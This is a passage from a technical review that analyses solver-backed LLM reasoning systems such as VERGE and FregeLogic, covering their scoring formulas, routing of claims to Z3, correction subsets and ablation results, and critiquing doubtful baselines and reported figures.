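The judges check vague and commonsense claims without using a formula. According to the list of settings, all five verdicts come from one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they may share the same mistakes.

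The joint test is necessary because claims can be possible separately but not together. In a law school question from the paper, six students give reports over three days, one each morning and one each afternoon. Olivia and Robert can report only in the morning. The model chose the option that gives the three mornings to Robert, George and Helen, in that order. Z3 found each placement possible on its own, but together they leave no morning for Olivia.

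VERGE represents each vague claim as a single true-or-false variable because the claim has no formula that Z3 could use in this test. Such a variable can't conflict with anything by itself, so the model also writes linking axioms, which are formulas that connect the variable to the rest of the problem.

For example, let s stand for "Ben speaks soon after Ana". A sensible linking axiom is "if s, then a < b". If an answer claims both s and that Ben speaks first, Z3 finds the conflict, which it would miss without the axiom. An axiom that is too strong causes the opposite error. With "if s, then b = a + 1", Z3 would reject s for the order Ana, Cy, Ben, although many people would say that Ben speaks soon after Ana in that order.

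The solver takes these axioms on trust, just as it does the premises that VeriCoT adds. Its verdict on a conflict that involves a vague claim is only as good as the model's reading of the vague word. (Logitext, a later system, treats vague conditions differently.)

### How VERGE scores an answer

Each claim receives a value: 1.0 if it is entailed, 0.9 if it passes the soft check, 0.7 if it is possible and 0 if it fails. VERGE combines the values with this formula:

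score = μ × max(0.5, 1 − σ / (μ + ε))

Here μ is the weighted mean of the values, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The standard deviation lowers the score of answers that mix strong and weak claims. The formula amounts to μ − σ when σ is at most half of μ, and the penalty never exceeds half of μ.

Suppose an answer has one entailed claim, one that passed the soft check and one that is possible. Their values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 have a mean of 0.867 and a standard deviation of 0.125, which gives a score of 0.742, just below the threshold of 0.75. The table shows this case and others, with all claims weighted equally. Answers are marked "Accepted" on the assumption that the joint test succeeds.

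| Claims in the answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entailed, one soft pass, one possible | 0.867 | 0.125 | 0.742 | no |
| All soft passes | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | yes |
| One entailed, nine soft passes | 0.910 | 0.030 | 0.880 | yes |
| Half entailed, half soft passes | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 | yes |
| All possible | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | no |
| Four entailed, one contradicted | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.400 | no |
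| 22 entailed, one contradicted | 0.957 | 0.204 | 0.753 | yes |

An answer can thus pass with a score of 0.90 although the solver has proved none of it. Proving one claim out of ten lowers the score to 0.88, because it makes the values less uniform. VERGE can also accept a long answer, such as one with 23 claims, when the solver has refuted one of them, since the joint test skips contradicted claims and the other 22 outweigh it. VERGE therefore calls an answer "verified" if it scores well enough and the claims that weren't skipped don't conflict, even if the solver hasn't proved the answer.

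The values can also give vague wording a higher score than precise wording. If the text leaves the position of Cy's talk open, "Cy speaks second" is possible and gets 0.7. "Cy speaks fairly early" would go to the judges and could get 0.9. A model revising its answer could therefore raise its score by making the answer less precise.

Questions about what *could* be true are also difficult for VERGE, because a correct answer needs only to be possible. Many AR-LSAT questions are of this kind, including the one about the student reports. In the second round, the model gave the correct answer, with Olivia, Robert and Irving in the morning slots. Z3 found two of its five claims entailed and three possible. By the formula, this answer scores 0.67 and fails. The paper reports a score of 0.965 and marks the answer as verified, because it gives the three possible claims 0.95 each instead of 0.7. The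 example evidently did not follow the published rule, under which VERGE would seem unable to accept many correct answers of this type.

### Choosing which claim to revise

When the joint test fails, VERGE looks for a minimal correction subset, which is a set of claims whose removal restores consistency when removing only some of them would not. Grégoire, Lagniez and Mazure (2014), in *An Experimentally Efficient Method for (MSS,CoMSS) Partitioning*, mention that such subsets were already used to diagnose faults and repair inconsistent knowledge bases.

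VERGE finds such a set with a greedy search. It sorts the claims from highest to lowest confidence, starts with only the formulas for the text, and adds one claim at a time. It keeps the claim if the set is still satisfiable; otherwise, it leaves the claim out and marks it for revision.

Suppose the translation in the three-speaker example omits the premise that Ben is not last. The answer claims that Ana is first, Cy is second and Ben is second. The correct order is Ana, Ben, Cy, so only the claim about Cy is false. But without the omitted premise, each claim is possible on its own, and the conflict appears only in the joint test.

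| Claim examined | Orders that still fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is first | Ana, Ben, Cy; Ana, Cy, Ben | kept |
| Cy is second | Ana, Cy, Ben | kept |
| Ben is second | none | marked for revision |

The search has marked the true claim, "Ben is second", and kept the false one, "Cy is second". If it had examined the claim about Ben first, it would have marked the claim about Cy instead. Both results are valid minimal correction subsets because removing either claim restores consistency, and the incomplete formulas give no reason to prefer one over the other. If the formulas had included the lost premise, Z3 would have found that "Cy is second" contradicts the premises even without the other claims, and the claim would not have reached this search.

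Sorting by confidence is meant to protect the stronger claims. Singh and colleagues report that in preliminary tests it made the feedback much more stable than a random order did, but stable feedback can still be consistently wrong. In the pseudocode, the confidence of a claim sent to the solver comes from the vote on its translations. That vote measures agreement about what the claim means, which is not evidence that the claim is true. "Cy is second" and "Ben is second" are equally easy to translate, so their order could depend only on which one the model wrote first.

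The feedback then includes an instruction to correct the reasoning without weakening the premises. In the example, the model might move Ben to third place, which fits the incomplete formulas but contradicts the text. *VERUS-LM* (Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens, 2025) describes a system that uses conflicts to repair the translation. If the formulas for the background knowledge contradict each other, the system gives the model a minimal set of conflicting formulas and prompts it to repair them. VERGE also revises its translation of the text if the translation is inconsistent by itself, but it treats a conflict between claims as an error in the answer.

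Singh and colleagues describe the greedy search as an approximation and compare it with trying every subset. For 20 claims, the greedy search takes 20 solver calls, while trying every subset takes about a million. However, the greedy search, which Grégoire and colleagues call Basic Linear Search, always gives a minimal result, meaning that no marked claim can be put back without causing a conflict. Each marked claim conflicts with the claims kept up to that point, and VERGE never drops a kept claim, so the conflict remains at the end.

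However, the search does not always find the smallest possible set. Suppose the claims are "Ben is third", "Ben is second" and "Cy is third", and the premise about Ben is still missing. If the search starts with "Ben is third", it has to mark both of the others. Removing "Ben is third" alone would be enough, since the other two fit the order Ana, Ben, Cy. Finding a smallest set doesn't require trying every subset. Some existing methods use solvers built for problems of this kind, as Marques-Silva, Heras and colleagues note in *On Computing Minimal Correction Subsets*, the paper that Singh and colleagues cite for the greedy search.

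The feedback printed for the student reports does not match either method. It suggests changing the chosen option or Robert's slot. Moving only Robert would not help, because George and Helen would still occupy two of the three mornings, leaving one when Robert and Olivia each need one. Removing the claim about either George or Helen would restore consistency. With the confidence values in the paper, the greedy search would examine Helen's claim last and mark it. The model still found the right answer in the next round, but it changed all three placements, so the example gives little evidence about whether a precise correction subset helped. Singh and colleagues measure the effect of this feedback separately in an ablation.

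### Running time and "verified hallucinations"

VERGE takes 15 to 30 seconds per round for an answer with more than 20 claims, compared with about 2 seconds for ordinary chain of thought. Three rounds can take a minute and a half. Z3 verifies a claim in less than 0.2 seconds on average, so the language models probably account for most of the time. For 20 claims, each round requires 60 translations if all the claims go to the solver, or 100 verdicts if they all go to the judges. Singh and colleagues conclude that VERGE is unsuitable for conversation and other uses that require an answer in under a second.

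VERGE also warns of "verified hallucinations", which are false claims that pass the solver because of a mistranslation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a formula produces the expected verdict but isn't equivalent to a reference translation. Even when the translation is correct, the solver proves only that a claim follows from the text, so the claim may be false if the text is.

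Singh and colleagues recommend showing users which claims the solver proved and which only the judges supported, although they doubt that labels are enough for people who don't know the difference. The labels would have to be attached to individual claims, because an answer with half of its claims proved gets the same overall score of 0.90 as an answer with none proved.

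## What the solver, the routing and the feedback each add in VERGE

Singh and colleagues tested VERGE on six benchmarks, then removed or weakened one part at a time. Removing the solver lowered accuracy the most, by about 13 percentage points on average. Removing either the routing or the correction subsets lowered it by five or six points. VERGE's improvement over a plain model is harder to judge, because two of the six plain-model scores in the comparison look too low.

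Besides FOLIO, ProofWriter, ZebraLogic and AR-LSAT, the tests used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from fields such as physics, ethics and literature. The ablations used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025.

### Removing one part at a time

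One variant removes routing and sends every claim to the solver. Another removes the solver, so every claim goes to the model judges. Two more keep the solver but give the model less feedback, with one returning only the unsat core and the other only the fact that the answer failed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Full VERGE | No solver | No routing | No correction subsets | Pass/fail only | Unsat cores only |
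|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 84.7 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| ProofWriter | 89.9 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 91.0 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 72.5 | 85.3 |
| AR-LSAT | 91.7 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 83.0 | 89.2 | 89.4 |
| BBEH | 58.9 | 41.7 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 42.7 |
| HLE | 30.5 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 23.2 |
| Mean | 74.5 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 67.1 |

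Singh and colleagues calculate the percentage losses in two ways. For the correction subsets they compare the means, and 69.4 is 6.8 percent less than 74.5. For the solver they work out the percentage loss on each benchmark and average the six results, which gives 22.8 percent. The second method gives more weight to benchmarks with low scores, so a loss of 17.3 points on HLE counts as 57 percent, while 20.8 points on ZebraLogic counts as 23 percent.

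| Change | Reported drop | Drop in the mean | Mean of the six drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction subsets | 6.8% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| No routing | 8.3% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| No solver | 22.8% | 18.0% | 22.8% |
| Unsat cores only | 10.9% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| Pass/fail only | 15.3% | 15.3% | 18.4% |

The 10.9 percent reported for unsat cores does not match the result of either method. When the same method is used throughout, the solver is about 2.7 or 2.4 times as important as the correction subsets, while the reported figures imply a ratio of more than three. The solver still matters most, followed by the routing and then the correction subsets.

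The full system's scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.6 points over five runs. The ablated versions have no published error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

### Where the solver and the routing matter

The solver matters most on ZebraLogic, where accuracy falls from 91.0 to 70.2 percent without it, and it also helps a good deal on ProofWriter. Both benchmarks require long deductions from precise statements, which is what solvers do best. On FOLIO, removing the solver lowers accuracy by only 3.9 points.

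Routing, by contrast, makes no difference on ZebraLogic, where nearly every claim is precise enough for the solver, but without it accuracy on HLE falls by half, from 30.5 to 15.2 percent. Singh and colleagues explain that a solver can reject a sound commonsense claim because an axiom is missing. Much of routing's apparent advantage over the correction subsets comes from HLE. On the other five benchmarks, removing either one lowers average accuracy by about four points.

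The HLE results are also the hardest in the table to explain. The plain model scores 14.2 percent, the version with only judges 13.2 and the version with only the solver 15.2, yet using both checks more than doubles the score. This could happen if many questions mix calculations with factual claims. But the solver tests claims against the text of the question, which rarely contains the specialist knowledge needed to answer it. Singh and colleagues do not report how many HLE claims went to the solver or how many of its verdicts were usable, so readers cannot tell how it helped.

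The HLE score with plain chain of thought looks reasonable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B scores 5.2, 8.6 or 14.9 percent without tools, depending on how long it reasons, and 19.0 percent with tools at the highest setting. However, Singh and colleagues describe their version of HLE as 1,200 questions scored by multiple-choice accuracy. Guessing among five options would give about 20 percent, more than any of their three models scored with plain chain of thought, so the two sets of scores may not measure quite the same thing.

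### What the feedback adds

Removing the solver also removes the feedback it generates. A solver that reports only failure raises the mean from 61.1 to 63.0 percent, and one that also returns the unsat core raises it to 67.1. The full system reaches 74.5. So most of the solver's contribution seems to come from the details it gives the model for the next attempt. The same pattern is clear on ZebraLogic, where the score is 70.2 percent without a solver, 72.5 with pass/fail feedback, 85.3 with unsat cores and 91.0 with the full system.

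One comparison doesn't fit this progression. VERGE's mean is 69.4 percent without correction subsets but 67.1 percent with only unsat cores, although neither version has correction subsets. The second version probably loses more of the feedback. VERGE normally also lists claims that conflict with each other and warns about doubtful translations. The version without correction subsets may keep these messages, while "unsat cores only" presumably drops them. Singh and colleagues don't define the variants closely enough to confirm this.

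On AR-LSAT the order is reversed. Accuracy is 83.0 percent without correction subsets, 89.4 with only unsat cores and 89.2 with only pass/fail feedback. Singh and colleagues cite the fall from the full system's 91.7 to 83.0 as evidence that scheduling problems need precise guidance about what to delete. But the pass/fail version, which gives the least guidance, lost only 2.5 points. The version without correction subsets scored below the plain model's 87.8, so its remaining feedback probably misled the model. An experiment that changed one message at a time would give a clearer answer.

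### A very low starting point on FOLIO

The next table compares plain chain of thought with VERGE. The last column shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which acts as judge, performs by itself.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, plain | VERGE, no solver | Full VERGE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0 | 80.8 | 84.7 | 70.4 |
| ProofWriter | 52.4 | 75.8 | 89.9 | 71.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0 | 70.2 | 91.0 | 52.0 |
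| AR-LSAT | 87.8 | 84.6 | 91.7 | 61.7 |
| BBEH | 38.4 | 41.7 | 58.9 | 33.0 |
| HLE | 14.2 | 13.2 | 30.5 | 5.8 |
| Mean | 51.5 | 61.1 | 74.5 | 49.1 |

VERGE's largest gain in the paper is on FOLIO, where it scores 52.7 points above the plain model, but it still gains 48.8 points without the solver. The FOLIO result is therefore very little evidence about the effect of formal verification.

The 32.0 percent is also hard to believe. FOLIO has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. Hu and colleagues tested seven other models on FOLIO with plain chain of thought and found scores from 48.3 to 79.3 percent. The two lowest scores came from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored 75.3 percent in the LINC experiments of 2023, and GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller version of the model tested here, scored 40.4 percent. A model that answers 88 percent of law school logic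 questions correctly should not do worse than guessing on FOLIO. A fault in the prompt or the answer extraction seems more likely. The plain ProofWriter score also looks suspicious, because the smaller model beat the larger one by 22 points.

Having a model write Z3 code is a much simpler method than VERGE and does about as well on this benchmark. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 203 FOLIO questions with checked labels. The model scored 73.9 percent with chain of thought and 86.7 percent when it wrote Z3 code. Of the 26 additional correct answers, 20 were on false statements. This is a better result for translation than Canoğlu and Qara found, perhaps because correct deductions no longer count as errors under the corrected labels.

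The choice of judge also complicates the comparison, because Claude checks GPT-OSS-120B's work in the version without a solver. That version gains most over plain GPT-OSS-120B on FOLIO and ProofWriter, the two benchmarks where Claude is the stronger model. It does worse than plain GPT-OSS-120B on ZebraLogic, AR-LSAT and HLE, where Claude is weaker. This suggests that the judges' ability limits what the soft check can do. But the pattern arises partly because both comparisons use the same plain GPT-OSS-120B scores, so an artificially low FOLIO score would inflate both the version's gain and Claude's lead. Using GPT-OSS-120B as its own judge would help to separate the two explanations.

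On ZebraLogic, removing the solver lowers VERGE's score by 20.8 points, but full VERGE beats the plain model by only 7.0. The loss exceeds the gain because judges without a solver make the plain model's answers worse. On AR-LSAT, the loss is 7.1 points and the gain is 3.9.

On the five benchmarks other than FOLIO, however, nearly all the improvement depends on the solver and its feedback. The mean across these five rises from 55.4 percent for the plain model to 57.1 with judges alone and 72.4 with full VERGE.

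### Three different average gains

VERGE's abstract reports an average uplift of 18.7 percent "at convergence" over single-pass methods with GPT-OSS-120B. A later passage on convergence gives an average gain of 9.3 points. The benchmark scores show a gain of 23.0 points over plain chain of thought, a relative gain of 45 percent. Singh and colleagues do not explain how the three figures relate. The gain for GPT-OSS-20B is 18.8 points, close to the figure in the abstract, but the abstract names the larger model.

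Replacing the two doubtful baselines gives a rough but more realistic estimate of VERGE's gain. Canoğlu and Qara's five models averaged 80.9 percent on FOLIO and 87.0 percent on ProofWriter with chain of thought. Using those scores instead of 32.0 and 52.4 reduces VERGE's average advantage from 23 points to about 9. This may underestimate the gain, because most of those models are newer than GPT-OSS-120B.

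VERGE also used far more computation than the methods it beat. Singh and colleagues compared it with self-consistency, which takes a vote over three sampled answers, and self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer over three rounds. They describe the budgets as comparable because VERGE also had three rounds, but a VERGE round can involve dozens of translations and judge verdicts as well as a new answer.

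Some of the older solver-based systems scored implausibly low when rerun. Logic-LM scored 19.9 percent on AR-LSAT with GPT-OSS-120B, less than half of what it achieved with GPT-4 in 2023. LINC scored 47.5 percent on FOLIO, compared with 72.5 in its original test. Singh and colleagues used the official code and attribute the low scores to invalid translations that make the solver fail silently. The newer model is generally much stronger, so the cause may be that the old prompts and parsers didn't suit its output. Beating these reruns is therefore weak evidence that VERGE's design is better.

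VERGE's 91.0 percent on ZebraLogic is a good score for GPT-OSS-120B, but an older reasoning model scored slightly higher without a solver. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, which dates from January 2025, had the best result on the official leaderboard in June 2026, at 91.7 percent.

### Is there a formalization barrier?

Singh and colleagues argue that VERGE can help a model reason only if the model is large enough to write valid solver code, a threshold they call the formalization barrier. Below it, they write, the solver does little more than check syntax. About 30 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's code was valid, compared with more than 90 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

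The accuracy figures do not show such a barrier. All but the first row are averages over the six benchmarks.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solver code | about 30% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Plain chain of thought | 51.4% | 51.5% | 49.1% |
| Full VERGE | 70.2% | 74.5% | 66.2% |
| Gain from VERGE | 18.8 points | 23.0 points | 17.1 points |
| Loss without correction subsets | 7.8 points | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

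GPT-OSS-20B gained more from VERGE than Claude did, and it scored highest of the three on FOLIO, at 89.2 percent. It also lost the most when Singh and colleagues removed the correction subsets. The barrier predicts the reverse, because a correction subset is useful only if the formulas behind it are valid.

VERGE's fallback must be part of the explanation. When a claim's code fails, the claim goes to the judges instead. With 30 percent valid code, most of the small model's claims would go to the judges, so Claude would do much of the checking. Even the version without routing, which is meant to send everything to the solver, scored 86.7 percent on FOLIO with GPT-OSS-20B. The fallback does not explain the effect of the correction subsets, however.

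The model size at which the barrier falls is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues put it at 70 billion parameters in their conclusions, but they tested no model between 20 and 120 billion, and Anthropic has not published the size of Claude. Wang and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote formulas about as well as GPT-5.

The format of the code probably matters more than the size of the model. Proof of Thought, which uses JSON-based programs, scored 94.0 percent on ProofWriter with the same GPT-OSS-20B, which would be very unlikely if 70 percent of its programs had failed. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* reports that GPT-OSS-20B solved 48.9 percent of ZebraLogic puzzles by itself and 71.6 percent with Logic-LM's method, with output limited to about 4,000 tokens. VERGE has the model write its programs in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, which has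 many brackets and requires a declaration for every name. A model that fails in that language may still be able to formalize a problem.

ProofWriter is also the one benchmark where VERGE lost to another system. Proof of Thought beat it with all three models:

| Benchmark and system | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, Proof of Thought | 94.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
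| ProofWriter, VERGE | 85.2 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| FOLIO, Proof of Thought | 48.8 | 54.2 | 58.1 |
| FOLIO, VERGE | 89.2 | 84.7 | 87.9 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessary steps. ProofWriter's rules are so regular that a model can translate the whole problem at once, and splitting an answer into claims only adds chances for error. On FOLIO, where the sentences are more natural, VERGE was 30 to 40 points ahead. A practical system could try a full translation first on rigidly worded problems and check individual claims only when that fails.

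### A small test of the router

The routing helps only if the model sorts claims correctly. Singh and colleagues tested this on 54 claims: 22 precise ones from FOLIO and AR-LSAT, 20 vague or commonsense ones, and 12 written to mislead a classifier that relies on keywords. For example, "The team gave 110% effort" should go to the judges even though it contains a number, while "The score was 110 points" should go to the solver. "It follows that he felt sad" is not a deduction, although it is worded like one.

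The router sorted 94 percent of the claims correctly. The published precision and recall correspond to three errors: the router sent one of the 32 claims meant for the judges to the solver, and two of the 22 meant for the solver to the judges. With only 54 claims, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 85 and 98 percent.

Singh and colleagues call the first kind of error safe because VERGE can still pass the claim to the judges if it doesn't translate well. VERGE does this when the code fails or the three translations disagree. If the model wrote "effort = 110" three times, the claim would stay with the solver. VERGE has no such way to recover from the second kind of error, so a false claim about numbers that reaches the judges can pass with a value of 0.9, even if the solver would have refuted it.

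The test also uses selected sentences, but in practice the router has to sort claims from a model's own answers. Singh and colleagues don't report its accuracy on those claims, or the share of claims it sends to the solver on each benchmark.

In a second small test, Singh and colleagues checked whether VERGE follows a text that contradicts what the model expects. They changed conditions in the text, for instance by replacing "banned" with "permitted", altering a numerical threshold or swapping the order of two events. VERGE changed its answer correctly for all four kinds of change, with an average verification score of 0.91. The paper does not give the number of examples or the plain model's result, so the test does not show that VERGE was responsible for the correct answers.

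### Ten rounds of revision

The benchmark scores come from runs of at most three rounds, but Singh and colleagues also ran VERGE for ten. Accuracy rose steadily on all six benchmarks and levelled off after an average of 6.2 rounds. With self-refinement but no solver, accuracy usually fell. They regard this as their strongest statistical evidence, because steady improvement matters more in practice than a high peak.

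The VERGE paper measures the trend in accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if accuracy rises in every round and −1 if it falls in every round. VERGE had a tau of 1.0 on every benchmark, while self-refinement averaged −0.84. The paper also reports that self-refinement became worse in 85.2 percent of "trials". These are probably changes from one round to the next, since the test statistic fits 46 declines in 54 such changes, nine for each benchmark. The changes are not independent, because each round revises the previous answer, so the reported significance is probably too strong.

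The comparison favours VERGE in two ways. VERGE keeps the highest-scoring answer from all rounds, so a bad revision need not replace a good answer, as it would in a self-refinement loop that returns its latest answer. VERGE also gets outside verdicts from Claude, while in self-refinement the model criticises its own answers. Running the version without a solver for ten rounds would have shown whether the steady rise needs formal checks, but Singh and colleagues report no such run.

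Further rounds also take more time. For an answer with more than 20 claims, six rounds take between a minute and a half and three minutes.

### A rule engine in place of Z3

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a similar test of the symbolic part of a hybrid system. A language model extracted facts from a text. The test then compared the verdict from a rule engine, which applied a fixed rule to the facts, with the model's own verdict on the same facts. The system used the reasoner Pellet instead of an SMT solver, although an earlier version used SMT.

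They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on three tasks with 94 cases each. One task is to recognise hearsay under the US rules of evidence. A witness's testimony that Susan told her Tom was in town is hearsay if the aim is to prove that Tom was in town. Testimony that Arthur told Bill in English that Mary robbed a bank isn't hearsay if the aim is only to prove that Arthur knew English. The other two tasks are to judge whether a scientific abstract describes applying a method to a given task, and whether a statement follows from a clinical trial's entry criteria.

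The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of actual positives that a method finds. The first column gives the scores when the model answers directly after seeing a few examples.

| Task | Direct answer | Extracted facts, model decides | Extracted facts, rule engine decides | Effect of the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial criteria | 70.8 | 54.6 | 74.5 | +19.9 |
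| Method application | 81.7 | 80.4 | 88.9 | +8.5 |
| Hearsay | 73.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | +0.7 |
| Average | 75.2 | 70.1 | 79.8 | +9.7 |

The engine adds 9.7 points to the version that extracts facts and leaves the decision to the model. The complete system beats a direct answer by only 4.6 points, because extracting the facts without the engine was worse than answering directly. As with VERGE on ZebraLogic, the symbolic part makes up for a loss that the rest of the system causes. In plain accuracy, the complete system scored 80.0 percent and the direct answer 78.4.

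The largest effect comes from the simplest rule. On the clinical trial task, the model records whether the statement follows from the criteria, and the rule labels the statement as following if the model recorded that it does. The engine has almost nothing to deduce, and a single line of ordinary code could do the same. Its 19.9-point advantage comes from using the recorded judgement directly, since the model often contradicts that judgement when asked for a final verdict. Sadowski and Chudziak likewise conclude that the extra decision by the model introduces new errors.

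A few models also account for much of the effect. On method application, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 94.4 percent with the engine and 49.3 percent without it. Excluding that model reduces the average effect on the task from 8.5 to 4.9 points. The effect also depends on how the questions are worded. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the models about each condition and its opposite, the engine's average contribution fell from 9.7 to 2.3 points.

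The engine made almost no difference on hearsay, because the hard part is interpreting what a statement is meant to prove. On a fourth task, diagnosing upper respiratory infections, the system scored 14.5 percent, while answering directly scored 97.9 percent. The models extracted the symptoms as instructed, but the same symptoms can fit several diagnoses, so no fixed rule based on symptoms could identify the right one.

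## Deciding when to call a solver, and which one: FregeLogic and adaptive selection

VERGE chooses between the solver and the judges based on the type of each claim. FregeLogic, from April 2026, instead calls Z3 only when several language models disagree. A system from October 2025 sends every problem to one of four solvers, depending on the type of problem.

### Believable but invalid

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Akinfaderin and Diallo built it for a competition in SemEval, a long-running series of language processing contests. The competition targets the content effect, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject a valid one because its conclusion is not.

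One training example, shortened here, states that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and concludes that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow. In first-order logic, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all", the argument becomes:

- Premise: ∃x (Canine(x) ∧ ¬Fish(x))
- Premise: ∀x (Fish(x) → ¬Mammal(x))
- Conclusion: ∀x (Canine(x) → Mammal(x))

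Z3 tests the premises together with the negated conclusion, "there is a canine that is not a mammal". A world with one fish and one canine that is neither fish nor mammal satisfies all of these statements, so the argument is invalid. Z3 would return the same result if invented words replaced the animal names.

FregeLogic also follows Aristotle in assuming that "all S are P" and "no S are P" imply that at least one S exists. Modern logic doesn't assume this, so the formulas have to include it.

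The competition measures the content effect by comparing accuracy on four groups of arguments, which are valid or invalid (V or I) and believable or unbelievable (B or U):

content effect = ¼ × (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)

Only the gaps VB − VU and IB − IU depend on believability. The other two reflect a general preference for answering "valid" or "invalid".

### Z3 as a tiebreaker

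Five classifiers vote on each syllogism. Each classifier combines one of three open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-32B) with one of four prompts. If the vote is 3–2, a model extracts the terms and the form of each sentence, a program writes the formulas, and Z3 determines the answer. Otherwise, the majority vote is the answer. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested this on the 960 training syllogisms by cross-validation, choosing the five classifiers on one part of the data and scoring them on another. They did not use a separate test set.

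| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.4% | 3.39 |
| Z3 decides 3–2 votes | 94.3% | 2.85 |
| Z3 decides 3–2 and 4–1 votes | 91.7% | 6.15 |
| Z3 decides everything | 74.7% | 26.28 |

Z3 received 76 of the 960 cases. It overruled the majority in 30 of them, correctly in 19 and wrongly in 11, for a net gain of eight correct answers.

By itself, Z3 was right on 97.6 percent of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2 percent of the valid ones. A mistake in extracting the structure usually makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid. In one case the model read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No humans are made of glass", and Z3 rejected a valid argument. All 11 wrong corrections were rejections of this kind.

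Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute all 11 to extraction, but one of their three published examples has another cause. In that example, the premises are that all roses are flowers and that no flower is a tree, and the conclusion is that some trees are not roses. This follows only if trees exist. FregeLogic's formulas guarantee that roses and flowers exist, but not that trees do, so Z3 would reject the argument even if the extraction were perfect.

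The accuracy for each group shows where the tiebreaker helped:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| With Z3 on 3–2 votes | 95.6% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 93.5% |

The majority answered "valid" too often, and Z3 answers "invalid" too often, so the two biases partly cancel. The gaps due to believability did not shrink overall. The gap grew from 0.1 to 1.8 points among valid arguments, while among invalid ones it reversed direction, going from 1.7 points to 1.0.

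The reported fall in the content effect, from 3.39 to 2.85, is also too small to mean much. Even a model with no bias would show some difference between small groups by chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, derive the expected value for an unbiased model with accuracy a and N arguments in each group:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

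This gives 3.8 at FregeLogic's accuracy, with about 48 arguments per group in each round of testing. Both of FregeLogic's figures are lower.

### Does disagreement signal error?

FregeLogic treats a close vote as a sign that believability has misled some of the models. The majority was indeed wrong far more often in close votes, at roughly 35 percent compared with 4 percent in the others. These rates are estimates. The majority was wrong in about 63 of the 960 cases, and the published figures suggest that about 27 of these errors were among the 76 close votes. Z3 corrected 19 of the 27, and its accuracy on close votes implies that it left about eight uncorrected.

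But there were so many other votes that they still contained about 36 errors, more than half of the total. Z3 did not check these, so even a perfect solver with a perfect translation would have raised accuracy only to about 96 percent.

The yes-or-no format makes shared mistakes harder to detect. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) explains that agreement is good evidence when wrong answers would be spread over many options. When the only options are "valid" and "invalid", all wrong votes are for the same answer, so even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

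Models also make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made them worth about as much as 3.5 independent ones. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than three, and FregeLogic's five come from only three models. Using stronger models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

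The error rate of unanimous panels depends heavily on the questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel agreed on an answer marked wrong for 6 of 198 problems, but two of those answers were actually right. The other four reflected shared conventions or assumptions, such as the same faulty model of a physics problem. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13 to 22 percent of unanimous answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks, and 79 percent were wrong on a much harder one.

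*Unanimously Wrong* also tested ways of exposing these errors. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it counter-evidence found by retrieval reversed 14 to 27 percent of the wrong answers and only 3 to 6 percent of the right ones. A solver could also supply new evidence about a unanimous answer, but FregeLogic doesn't call one when the answers are unanimous.

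### Sending every syllogism to a fixed procedure

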